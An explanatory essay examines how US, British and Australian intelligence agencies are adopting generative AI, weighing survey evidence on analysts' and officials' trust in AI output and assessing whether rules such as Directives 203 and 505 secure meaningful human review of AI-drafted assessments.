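In an April 2026 speech, CIA Deputy Director Ellis promised that AI would not think for the agency's analysts, but also said that AI "coworkers" would "help draft key judgments", the news site Government Executive reports. These tools would also edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sound analysis), and flag trends for analysts to review.

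Flagging trends can be decision support, but drafting key judgements is co-authorship of an assessment's main conclusions. The promise would hold only if analysts reached their own answer before reading the draft or examined it critically afterwards. Press accounts of the speech do not mention a rule requiring either.

Ellis expects the coworkers to be part of all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reports. Within a decade, according to Government Executive, the agency plans to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams of agents. An officer in charge of ten agents could not weigh everything they had read, so for some questions the officer would be delegating the judgement to them. A president who had handed a question to the CIA might then be relying on the agents' judgement without knowing it.

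The CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report may already have gone beyond decision support, but accounts of it disagree. Semafor reports that no human was involved in writing it. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, which reproduces part of a Politico article, calls the report "autonomous". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, based on the same article, calls it "fully autonomous" but adds that Ellis stressed that humans would continue to make the important decisions. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the report only "AI-assisted", which would normally mean that a person wrote it with help.

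These accounts all come from one speech, and none of them quotes Ellis's own words about the report, so the number of outlets using "autonomous" is little evidence that the word is accurate. The accounts may even describe the same event. If a model wrote the whole text and an officer approved it for release, one listener could call that autonomous and another assisted.

The kind of report also matters. *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a Legal Tech Monitor blog post by someone who heard the speech, describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. The directorate's reports mainly pass on what sources have said, and other officers then work out what it means. If the blog post is right, the AI may have written up collected information without making any analytic judgement. No other account mentions the directorate, so this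 is only a possibility.

Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive who spoke at the same event, proposed a different limit. He wanted analysts to be free to experiment broadly with AI as long as policymakers never saw the unrefined outputs, according to SCSP. Under this approach, AI could draft almost anything inside the agency, and much would depend on how analysts revised the drafts before they left.

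In a talk covered by CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top*, Jay Harless, the NGA's director of human development, said the agency was working out which tasks to automate, which to augment with AI and which to keep "purely human". Harless said that some things will always stay with humans, but the article does not list any. Harless's deputy, Sasha Muth, expected to spend much of that year on the structures for when and how analysts use AI, as part of a change lasting three to five years.

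Sorting by task works for simple cases such as counting aircraft on a runway, which can go under "automated" without much argument. Most of the five tasks above would go under "augmented", which covers both the analyst who challenges a draft and the one who signs it unread. Automating one task can also affect people's ability to do another over time. CyberScoop reports Muth's fear that "we're going to lose a lot of our expertise" by automating functions without doing enough to modernise job requirements. If new imagery analysts learn what an ordinary airfield looks like by counting its aircraft, automating the count could leave the agency with fewer people able to do the purely human work later.

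### "Just another software tool"

The 2024 study by SCSP and ASPI is the fullest public record of how practitioners saw these questions. It reports that some of them consider AI "just another software tool", which analysts will have to learn to use, and think the agencies' existing ways of adopting technology are good enough. If that is right, decision support needs no special protection, because AI is no more a co-author of an analyst's work than other software is.

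SCSP and ASPI ran two rounds of workshops, each held simultaneously in Canberra and Washington. The first, in November 2023, looked at current uses of AI and the obstacles to adopting it, and the second, in February 2024, worked on recommendations. The two think tanks also reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Intelligence professionals from both countries contributed, including some from the CIA, the NGA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence. Employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, also contributed.

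The study was not a survey, and it does not give the number of people who saw AI as just another tool. SCSP and ASPI used "practitioners" to mean anyone who had worked as an analyst, alongside analysts or in support of them. The study is good evidence that some practitioners held this attitude, but it can't show how common it was among analysts in either country.

In the workshops, "technologists", who included former government executives and vendor representatives, expected AI to produce more valuable assessments, more quickly and on more subjects. Practitioners, by contrast, expected it to help generate ideas, test hypotheses and carry out "simple, low-risk analytic functions".

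The two groups also differed over whether policymakers should be able to directly question an AI system that draws on finished intelligence reports. Technologists saw this as a natural extension of letting policymakers search the reports. Practitioners were wary because the system might invent things, and they wanted its answers to meet the same standards as human-written analysis. Their caution is reasonable because, even if every sentence in an answer came from an approved report, the selection would be new and no analyst would have made it.

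All the participants agreed that generative AI was not about to take over from human analysts, but the study reports their view inconsistently. In the main text, they agree that for now it "would not replace" analysts, but a highlighted version of the same passage has "should not replace". The first wording is a forecast that better models could overturn, while the second is a recommendation that people could hold to however good the models became.

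SCSP and ASPI disagreed with the practitioners. They judged that future AI would be powerful enough to transform intelligence analysis, and that systems would eventually apply analysts' own methods to policymakers' questions. They urged managers to plan for the AI of three to five years ahead. Part of the disagreement is about dates, because a practitioner who had tried an early chatbot in 2023 could be right to call it a tool even if SCSP and ASPI are right about AI in 2028.

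Agencies have since become willing to give generative AI a wider range of work. In 2024, managers who allowed it often limited it to narrow uses such as summarising, but the CIA now plans to have it help draft key judgements. SCSP and ASPI wrote that an analyst "might one day" send an AI agent to find gaps in what an agency knows, and by 2026 a senior NGA officer was using agents at work.

Some people with experience of the profession now argue for much broader changes than adopting a new tool. In December 2025, Grunspan and colleagues set out a three-phase plan for changing human roles, AI capabilities and data systems together. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, goes further, seeing growing pressure for "radical change" in how intelligence works and warning that the agencies could become obsolete without it.

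Others remain unconvinced. Pfaff argues that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model, if prompted, will generate text saying that it cannot generate new knowledge. That is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own abilities may be wrong. It is unclear how many practitioners would still call AI just another software tool, because all of these articles are by people who chose to write about AI and no follow-up to the 2024 workshops appears to be public.

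## Trust in AI among analysts, managers and the readers of intelligence

An analyst who calls AI just another software tool may or may not trust it, and "trust" can mean several things in a survey. In the border example, it could mean that the analyst believes the AI summary is accurate, understands how the tool produced it, or would defend it to a president who doubts it.

| Meaning of trust | A question that would measure it | What could change the answer |
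|---|---|---|
| Belief in accuracy | How often is the tool right about troop movements? | A record of its past results |
| Understanding | Why did the tool put this report at the top? | An explanation of how it ranks reports |
| Willingness to defend | Would you give this conclusion to the president as your own? | The reports behind the conclusion |

An analyst can have one kind of trust without the others. Many people believe a machine translation is accurate without knowing how the software works. An engineer may understand a ranking model well and have a low opinion of it for that reason. An analyst who has checked every line of a summary against the reports can defend that summary, even if they find the tool unreliable in general. If a survey's only question is "Do you trust AI?", the answer could refer to any of these kinds of trust.

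Willingness to defend an output also depends on the workplace. Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021) considered transparency and accountability together with collaboration and management in *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, an interview study from before the release of ChatGPT. These issues are hard to separate in practice. If a tool records which reports an analyst opened, a colleague can use the record to check the analyst's reasoning, and a manager can use it to see how fast the analyst works. An analyst who doesn't want to be timed might avoid the tool even if they think it is accurate. In a later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, Vogel (2026) argues that such human factors need attention before anyone designs or deploys AI for analysts.

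### How ten analysts came to trust SmartBook

*SmartBook*, a 2023 project, built software that drafts situation reports from news articles and links each claim to its source. Ten analysts with government and military experience tried the software, and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also took part in the study.

In interviews about AI in general, eight of the ten analysts held it to much the same standards as a human colleague. They wanted dependable information, clear reasoning and facts they could verify. Six of the ten were content to supervise it lightly, much as they would review a junior colleague's work. The other four wanted substantial control over, for example, which sources it used and how it told the story.

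The analysts then explored SmartBook on their own before the researchers showed them how it got from a question to a summary. At first they checked closely that its sources were authentic and that the software had represented them fairly, but they checked less as they got used to it. Eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Three saw no need for further research before trusting it, while three others thought it was necessary. Two said their trust depended on how much harm a mistake could do.

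The two decision-makers cared less about sourcing. They thought it was important, but less important than getting the information quickly and in the right format. They did not have time to complete the questionnaire, and two people are too few to show what decision-makers in general want.

The analysts, whose trust in SmartBook grew, may have been right to believe most of what they read in it. An expert analyst who edited 94 of the summaries to a professional standard removed less than 2.5% of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. But an automated check found that the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of SmartBook's sentences. The other 31% were not necessarily false, and the checker was itself an AI model that could make mistakes. Still, an analyst who stopped checking the citations would have been poorly prepared to defend some of the text.

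SmartBook, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, is now dated. The researchers contrasted its output with that of GPT-4 alone, which declined to answer a question about Russian troop movements because it had no current information. Chatbots that can search live sources no longer have that problem, and some now run on secret networks.

Later tools can also be harder to check. SmartBook gave its language model no more than five passages for each summary, which an analyst could read in a few minutes. An agent might search several databases and open hundreds of documents before writing. The comparison with a colleague has another weakness, because a supplier can quickly replace the model behind a chatbot. Some of what analysts have learned about its mistakes may then no longer apply.

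### What British officials wanted to know

The fullest study of the people who read intelligence is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It examines how analysts should tell senior officials about uncertainty in intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it.

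Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials talked through a simulated election security crisis. The officials received assessments that drew on invented but technically plausible results from an AI classifier.

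The officials scrutinised these results much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to work out its cause. For example, a model might show that 500 accounts had posted the same false claim without establishing who had organised them. They thought AI findings could justify an investigation, but before taking any high-stakes action they wanted support from sources that people could interpret.

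That demand is sensible, but it limits what AI can contribute. AI may be most valuable when it finds patterns too complex for a person to see, and there may be no other source to confirm them. Hughes and colleagues also point out that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the tool saved.

Interviewees generally thought that most finished assessments need say no more than that AI was used, because they saw the analyst as responsible for examining a tool's error rates and accounting for them in the conclusions. One interviewee said that a report had "gone wrong" if its readers needed any skill to interpret it. Another worry was that details about a tool might lead readers to give its results too much weight.

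In the exercise, the officials wanted a high level of assurance about the model, and a minority asked for technical details such as its past use and training. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues recommend giving every reader an assessment that needs no technical knowledge, and giving details of the system's performance to those who ask. Pfaff, writing in the CIA's journal in 2026, wants agencies to disclose more, by marking AI's contributions separately from human ones and describing the prompts that analysts used. A prompt would help another analyst repeat the work, but it may not reveal much about the result. For example, a president who read the prompt "Summarise the reports on the border" would not learn from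 it that the summary had left out four reports about ammunition and blood.

Even a well-informed analyst has to simplify a model's technical measures. Hughes and colleagues suggest reducing them to accuracy and consistency, then combining those two into one "statistical confidence" rating. The analyst would use the rating when choosing the standard terms for probability and confidence in an assessment.

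A single rating can hide a difference that matters to the decision. Suppose 300 fake accounts are active in an election, and a model flags 100 accounts, of which 90 are fake. The model is right about 90% of the accounts it flags, but it has found only 30% of the fakes. An official deciding whether to close the flagged accounts needs to know the 90%, while one deciding whether the influence campaign is over needs to know the 30%, because 210 fake accounts are still active. The analyst would have to know which decision the official faces before choosing a rating.

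Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes part of everyday life. Familiarity is a weak reason to ask for less, because a minister who plans holidays with a chatbot learns little about how well a different system detects fake accounts. Experience would make officials' trust more accurate only if it also taught them where the tools fail. The exercise may also have exaggerated officials' caution, because they knew researchers were watching and some may have wanted to appear careful.

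### Policymakers who would use AI without trusting it

American policymakers seemed more open to AI in SCSP's March 2023 survey. Few respondents were analysts, so the survey is mainly evidence about people who read intelligence. Kurata, an SCSP researcher, published the results with a colleague.

Of the 86 respondents, 66 (about 77%) said they were very or somewhat likely to use insights from AI tools with access to classified intelligence, but only 31 (36%) said they were likely to trust such insights. So at least 35 people said they were likely to use the insights but did not say they were likely to trust them. These answers are not necessarily inconsistent, because a policymaker might read an AI assessment as one view among several and act on it only if other evidence supported it.

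Thirty-eight respondents expected to view AI insights as similar in quality to those of human analysts, 10 as superior and 38 as inferior. Kurata combines the first two groups and reports that a majority saw AI as equal or better, but a larger majority, 88%, saw it as equal or worse.

These policymakers were imagining a tool that did not yet exist, since classified networks had nothing like ChatGPT at the time. SCSP also invited only people its staff already knew, and fewer than a third of those who replied were still in government. The officials in the British exercise had to consider a decision based on a particular AI result, which may have made them more cautious than a general question would have.

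More recent evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that received 111 responses to 350 invitations between April and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supported the survey. Most respondents had served in the US government, many in senior posts, but only 16% named intelligence as an area of expertise. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and did not aim for a representative sample.

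When asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 73% of respondents chose intelligence analysis and early warning. In their written answers, most expected AI to process far more data than people can, and many expected it to find connections that people would miss.

Respondents mentioned safeguards, including verification and a human in the loop, almost as often as benefits. Some called language models highly unreliable, and one thought AI should not be used for intelligence decisions at all. They disagreed about how far to trust AI to combine evidence from many sources. Some expected it to do this "far beyond the capabilities of humans", while others thought a human analyst would still have to check the result. Of the 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons, 62% put automation bias under time pressure among the top risks.

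The level of trust varies across these answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report the view that the national security community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. If so, persuading officials to trust AI more, or less, in every area would correct some of their mistakes and make others worse.

### Are analysts more sceptical than their managers?

Mitchell, Mariani and colleagues (2019), consultants at Deloitte, wrote that "analysts are most skeptical of AI" compared with technical staff, managers and executives. Their article, *The future of intelligence analysis*, has the same title as the later SCSP and ASPI study.

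The article's evidence, according to its endnotes, is *Automation with intelligence*, another Deloitte publication from the same year. It reports a May 2019 survey of 523 executives in a range of industries across 26 countries. The survey did not include intelligence analysts as a group, and ordinary staff did not answer for themselves.

Executives in the survey said how far different groups in their organisation supported its strategy for "intelligent automation", which combines AI with software that does routine office tasks. Among the 302 whose organisations had started automating, 74% described their workforce as supportive, compared with 82% for IT staff, 84% for managers and team leaders, and 87% for top executives. This order matches the claim about intelligence analysts, so Mitchell and colleagues seem to have taken "workforce" to mean "analysts".

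The survey found that company executives thought their staff were somewhat less keen on automation than they were. But they considered most staff supportive, and Deloitte presented the result as "strong support" for automation. Support for a company's strategy is also different from trust in a tool, since workers may believe that software is accurate and still oppose it because it threatens their jobs. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about whether intelligence analysts trust AI.

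A newer Deloitte survey, *Trust ID Workforce AI Report Q4 2025* (2025), does show a difference by rank, but it covers workers in general. Trust in AI fell by 46% among staff in one quarter, compared with 20% among managers and 5% among leaders. These figures are changes, so they don't show which group trusted AI least to begin with. Across the whole workforce, trust in generative AI fell by 29%, while average use fell only from 71% to 69%.

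The evidence from intelligence work is mixed and does not establish that analysts trust AI less than their managers do. SCSP and ASPI found practitioners more cautious than technologists, but also found managers doubtful enough to ban or restrict generative AI. Most of the SmartBook analysts, however, found the software reliable.

### Knowing the errors or having more to lose

Some analysts are clearly sceptical of AI, and their managers may or may not be less so. The analysts may be sceptical because they know its errors better. An analyst who reads the original reports can see when a summary has confused two generals with the same surname. If the analyst corrects the mistake before passing on the draft, the manager never sees it and may think the tool is better than it is.

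Another possible reason is that analysts have more to lose. Mitchell and colleagues argue that analysts "must stand behind their assessments even when powerful people may disagree", which makes them reluctant to rely on something they cannot explain. If so, an analyst may be wary even of a tool that rarely makes mistakes.

An analyst can look more sceptical of an AI tool than a manager does, even when they agree about how accurate it is, if the analyst has more to lose from an error. Suppose both believe that 2% of AI summaries contain a serious error, and that an hour of checking would always find it. If the analyst would lose the equivalent of 100 hours of work to an error, in corrections and damaged reputation, then skipping the check loses the analyst two hours on average (0.02 × 100), so an hour of checking is worthwhile. If the manager would lose only 20 hours to the same error, skipping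 the check loses the manager 0.4 hours on average, so the manager would rather skip it.

Some evidence suggests that the stakes affect trust in AI. Two of the ten SmartBook analysts said so directly. The British officials also demanded more assurance from AI than from other sources when they faced a high-stakes decision, and some of them knew too little about AI to have learned this caution from its errors. But their lack of knowledge could also explain part of the caution, since it is hard to trust a system when you can't follow the discussion about it.

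The evidence that scepticism comes from knowing the errors is weaker. The officials were more confident in AI for identifying events than for explaining causes, but this judgement about its abilities may have come from general impressions of AI. In the SmartBook study, people became more trusting as they got to know the software, so greater knowledge won't always make analysts more sceptical. The explanation could still be right, because experience should increase trust when a tool turns out to be better than people expected.

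Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues describe a US federal agency that introduced an AI system to generate leads for its investigators, who rarely followed them up. The investigators may have noticed errors in the leads or worried about having to defend them. But they were also producing their own leads and had limited time, so they may have ignored the AI's leads without judging their quality.

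How an agency should respond to the scepticism depends on its cause. If analysts are wary because a tool makes mistakes, the agency should improve it or publish its error rates for each task. If they are wary because they have to answer for its mistakes, it would help more to show them the evidence behind each output, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, or to share the responsibility when an approved tool fails.

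Mitchell and colleagues also suggest introducing AI through non-analytical work, such as matching analysts to tasks, so that analysts become comfortable with it. This might well make them trust AI more, but without good reason, since a tool that assigns work sensibly may still be bad at summarising reports.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give analysts the same tool, with the same error rate, and tell half of them that they would have to present the result to a senior official under their own name. If that half said they trusted the tool less, the difference would have to come from what they stood to lose, because both groups would have seen the same errors.

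## Human oversight as a rule and as a daily practice

American intelligence agencies' written rules set out who is responsible for an assessment, and some now cover AI. It is harder to find out what people do with AI output before relying on it. The best public statistics come from cybersecurity staff, who work under different rules and are mostly not intelligence analysts.

### What Directive 203 demands of an assessment

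The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out the main rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the standards to a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress required ODNI to put somebody in charge of the quality of analysis. The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

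Suppose an analyst writes that the troops on the border are probably there for an exercise. Under Directive 203, the analyst has to describe the sources, including how much access they had and why they might mislead. The analyst must also distinguish reported facts from assumptions and judgements. "Field hospitals have arrived" is a fact from a report, while "this army takes field hospitals on exercises" may be an assumption. If it is, the analyst has to explain what follows if it is wrong. The assessment should also consider other plausible explanations and name evidence that would change the conclusion.

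The rules on uncertainty are the most exact. Analysts must express likelihood in set terms, each with a range of percentages, and give the reasons for any uncertainty. Confidence is separate and depends on the quality of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the subject. The directive bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so an analyst may not write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

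Each agency must regularly evaluate its reports against these standards and give its analysts annual training in them. The public learns little from the evaluations. In 2023 the DIA's inspector general examined how well the agency applied the standards, but the public notice, *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (DIA Office of the Inspector General, 2023), mentions one recommendation without describing it or the findings.

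Directive 203 applies to American intelligence agencies and excludes purely law-enforcement information, so a bank's threat analysts and police analysts working only from crime records don't have to follow it.

### How AI output strains the standards

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, asks what a generative AI tool would have to do so that its user could meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. These require analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements, and to analyse alternatives.

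In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. An AI summary that says the suspect drove "evasively" replaces these three observations with a judgement that could be wrong, because the suspect might have been lost. To meet the standard, the tool would have to report the three facts, mark "evasive" as its own interpretation and cite the basis for it. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would also have to revise everything that depended on the suspect being the driver.

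Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their methodologies, and McMahon thinks this requirement is broad enough to include how they used AI. But if one program translated a source report and another ranked it, the analyst who reads it may not know about either program and so couldn't disclose them.

McMahon proposes adding a rule that analysts using generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule would make clear that the analyst is still responsible for the assessment. But it would be difficult to enforce, because a language model can also write the explanation. An analyst who accepts an AI draft could learn its reasons in ten minutes and repeat them to a manager, perhaps even believing them.

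Directive 203 has a similar weakness because the evaluations it requires are of finished reports. Evaluators can check whether a report describes its sources and discusses alternatives. Writing those passages usually took at least some thought before generative AI, but a model can now write a well-sourced paragraph on alternatives to a conclusion the analyst never questioned.

Even without AI, analysts can follow the standards mechanically. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It also argues that the standards were designed for a time when information was scarce and secret. Requiring more passages in each assessment would do little about either problem if software could write those passages.

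### The power to reject an AI output

ODNI issued a separate directive on AI in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), known as Directive 505, makes staff responsible for any analysis or decision they derive from AI. They must also "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate.

Directive 505 lets analysts reject AI output but does not require them to review it. An agency could comply by putting a "reject" button on every AI summary, even if its analysts approved them all unread. The directive is therefore weaker than a human-in-the-loop rule, which would make review compulsory.

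Other parts of the directive would help a reviewer. Agencies must audit their AI and keep its inputs and outputs traceable as far as is practical. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. However, most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified, so it largely does not cover an analyst who lawfully uses one on open material.

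Directive 505 took its minimum safeguards for risky uses of AI from a memorandum the Biden administration issued in October 2024. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced the Biden memorandum, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). It is unclear how many of the older safeguards still apply, but the analyst's power to reject an output does not depend on them.

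The new memorandum's main aim is faster adoption. A legal summary on Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), reports that the memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders new policy on governing AI in national security systems. The memorandum is also meant to stop suppliers from disabling or changing a system that the government relies on. This provision concerns control over suppliers, and an analyst could still have no practical way to check an AI-generated summary. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the White House said the memorandum would preserve clear lines of accountability and require annual reviews of AI guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on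 AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties.

ODNI has been drafting its own framework. In March 2026 Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* described a policy and standards meant to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other technology. Executive Gov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* (2026), published ahead of a September conference, still described ODNI as working on it. No final text appears to be public. Tulsi Gabbard led ODNI in March, but by October the director was Jay Clayton, who then also took charge of AI policy at the White House, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Because the framework is meant to speed adoption, it may include little guidance on how analysts should check AI output.

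### What Australia's inspector found

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, examined how six intelligence agencies used AI between January and April 2024. *Preliminary Inquiry* (Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, 2024) found that the agencies used it mainly to support human judgement and did not let it act or make decisions autonomously. A few wanted to explore more autonomous systems.

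The inspector had no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, but named automation bias as a challenge because relying too much on AI could devalue people's critical evaluation. The report recommends that agencies keep improving their approval processes, make AI easier to audit, and help shape national AI policy so that new laws fit intelligence work.

These findings come from written questions to the agencies and follow-up discussions. The report does not describe watching analysts at work or comparing AI outputs with finished assessments. The findings are good evidence that the agencies had policies and took them seriously, but an agency might not know how carefully its analysts read AI summaries, in which case it could not have told the inspector. The inquiry also took place before AI agents became widespread.

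### Five conditions for oversight

A rule that "a human reviews the output" leaves out most of what makes a review useful. In the border example, the analyst approves a one-page summary of 200 reports. That approval is a real check on the summary only if five conditions hold:

1. **A person reviews it.** The analyst reads the summary before it affects a decision.
2. **The person has the sources.** The analyst can open the reports behind each claim, and those the summary left out.
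3. **There is enough time.** The analyst can read some of those reports before the deadline.
4. **The person can recognise an error.** The analyst knows why supplies of blood matter.
5. **The person can overrule the system.** The analyst can reject the summary, and the rejection changes what the president reads.

An agency could check each of these conditions, for instance by logging how often analysts open the cited reports or by comparing the time a proper review takes with the time analysts have. One unmet condition can make the review useless, so an expert with full access but no time may do no better than a novice who has plenty of time.

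### Is the human in the loop "holding firm"?

The statement by SANS Institute that the human-in-the-loop model is "holding firm" in threat intelligence seems to be good news on the first condition.

The press release gives no figure to support its claim that human oversight is "holding firm". It does not report what share of outputs people review, how long they spend or how often they make changes. "Holding firm" also implies a comparison with earlier years, but the release gives no earlier measure of review. One sponsor's summary connects the claim with written comments in which respondents called human oversight essential. These comments show that those respondents value oversight, not that their teams practise it.

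This material does not show whether SANS asked about review at all. Answers to a question such as "What share of AI summaries does someone compare with the sources?" would still be self-reports, but they would be far more informative than general support for oversight. Without such a figure, "holding firm" is better read as SANS's description of the profession's attitude than as a measured result.

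Other results in the release give some reason for doubt. About 49% of programmes do not systematically gather feedback on how effective they are, so they may struggle to tell whether their reviews work. Lack of time to implement new processes was one of the two most common obstacles, at 44%. Teams without that time may also have had no time to set up a good review, although the question was not about checking AI.

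A broader SANS survey covers the rules around AI in more detail. For *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, published in July, Bromiley analysed answers from 536 IT and security professionals around the world. Only 13% were security administrators or analysts, and another 10% were analysts in security operations centres. About 8% worked in government. All their organisations were using AI or planning to, so the results don't cover organisations that had decided against it.

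In that survey, 41% said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% described informal use with no policy. Nearly half of the organisations using it therefore had no policy. Some people there may still review everything carefully, while a strict policy might ban staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot but not require them to check its answers.

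SANS found a similar gap in security operations centres, where 79% use AI and 36% have a defined workflow for it. If both figures are shares of all the centres, more than half of those using AI have no defined workflow, and so no fixed point at which a person must review the output.

Some respondents were willing to do without a person for certain tasks. Bromiley reports where they had confidence in AI decisions made without human interaction:

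| Security task | Respondents confident in AI alone |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first | 40% |
| Sorting and prioritising alerts | 37% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Spotting unusual behaviour | 29% |

Only 7% chose "none applicable", so most respondents seem to have had some confidence in unreviewed AI for at least one task. The question asked "how confident" they were, but they answered by ticking boxes, so a tick could mean anything from slight to complete confidence. It also measured whether respondents trusted unreviewed AI, not whether they relied on it.

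The survey's closest measure of practice was a question on how far organisations had got with AI. Among those using it, 7% chose "fully autonomous", which SANS defined as operating with very little oversight. That figure may understate unsupervised use, because the percentages suggest that people could choose only one answer, and a team that depended on unsupervised AI every day could instead have picked "mission-critical" or "mature production".

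### Leaders and practitioners disagree about the rules

Senior managers may believe that oversight is stronger than it is. SANS asked a separate group of 57 security leaders some of the questions it had asked practitioners. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley argues that, because the wording was identical, the gap reflects a real difference in perception. A programme that staff cannot see "is not governing much in practice", according to the survey report.

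This explanation is plausible, but identical wording does not rule out others. The leaders and practitioners were separate groups, and the results do not show that they came from the same organisations. The leaders may have worked at places that were more likely to have such a programme. The leader group was also small, so even if both groups had been random samples, the 14-point gap would have had a margin of error of about 14 points.

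Bromiley also suggests that some leaders contradicted themselves, because 44% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI policy. The two figures add up to 94%, so the two groups could be made up of different people. A better test would be to have leaders and staff in the same organisation describe its programme, and check whether they name the same review steps.

In the same survey, 63% of practitioners named difficulty seeing where AI is in use as a challenge in governing it. If nobody knows that there is an AI output to review, the first condition fails even though nobody has broken a rule. It can also fail if policymakers question an AI system directly, which The Cipher Brief says new platforms are beginning to allow.

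### Sources and time

A reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as the output. McMahon thinks any AI tool that analysts use must at least cite its source documents, so that they can open the originals and reproduce the finding. Someone still has to check those sources, because they may only partly support a sentence that cites them, as happened in SmartBook.

Bromiley found that transparency in AI decisions was one of security professionals' main concerns, named by 40%. If they cannot tell why a system reached a conclusion, they can either accept it without checking or spend time reviewing it manually.

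The time this takes makes the third condition the easiest to lose. For example, an analyst who needs 20 minutes to compare an AI draft with its sources can check 24 drafts in an eight-hour day with no other work. If the software produces 40 and the manager wants them all by evening, the analyst has an average of 12 minutes for each, but the agency can still truthfully report that a person approved every draft.

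Time pressure may also affect how analysts think before it causes an obvious mistake. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo*, a 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, that digital platforms which reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures are unintended, are built into the systems and seldom show up as immediate errors.

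If Edmondson is right, an agency could speed up its reviews for months without noticing any harm. Most of the drafts its analysts approved would be sound anyway, but the analysts might lose the habit of stopping to say that the evidence does not support an answer. Edmondson argues from professional experience, however, and did not measure how analysts' judgement changed after they adopted AI.

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives and explain uncertainty, but also to deliver their work in time for readers to act on it. A well-sourced assessment of a border build-up is no use as a warning if it arrives after the attack. Leaders are adding to the pressure for speed. "We have to move fast," CIA Director John Ratcliffe said of new technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Ratcliffe was talking about how the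 agency adopts tools, not how long an analyst should spend on a summary, but a faster rollout gives analysts less time to learn where each tool fails.

Some of the time a review takes is spent waiting for a manager to open an email, so a slower review is not always a better one. An agency could cut the waiting and give the analyst more time with the sources. It would need to measure waiting time and working time separately, because staff could meet a single "time to publish" target by cutting either.

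### Recognising an error

Reviewers do find errors, and the SANS AI survey gives a rough idea of how many. It asked how often in the past 12 months an AI security tool had given guidance that led the respondent's team in the wrong direction. About a third said never. The answers came in bands, so the exact average is unknown, but taking the lowest number in each band gives a minimum:

| Times misled in a year | Share of respondents | Lowest possible count | Contribution to the average |
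|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 1–5 | 23% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 6–10 | 20% | 6 | 1.20 |
| 11–20 | 13% | 11 | 1.43 |
| More than 20 | 9% | 21 | 1.89 |

The total is 4.75, so the average respondent's team noticed at least that many cases in a year, even if we count the few respondents who did not know or did not use AI as zero. The counts vary widely. The 9% in the top band account for about 40% of the total, and their true number could be far higher because the band has no upper limit.

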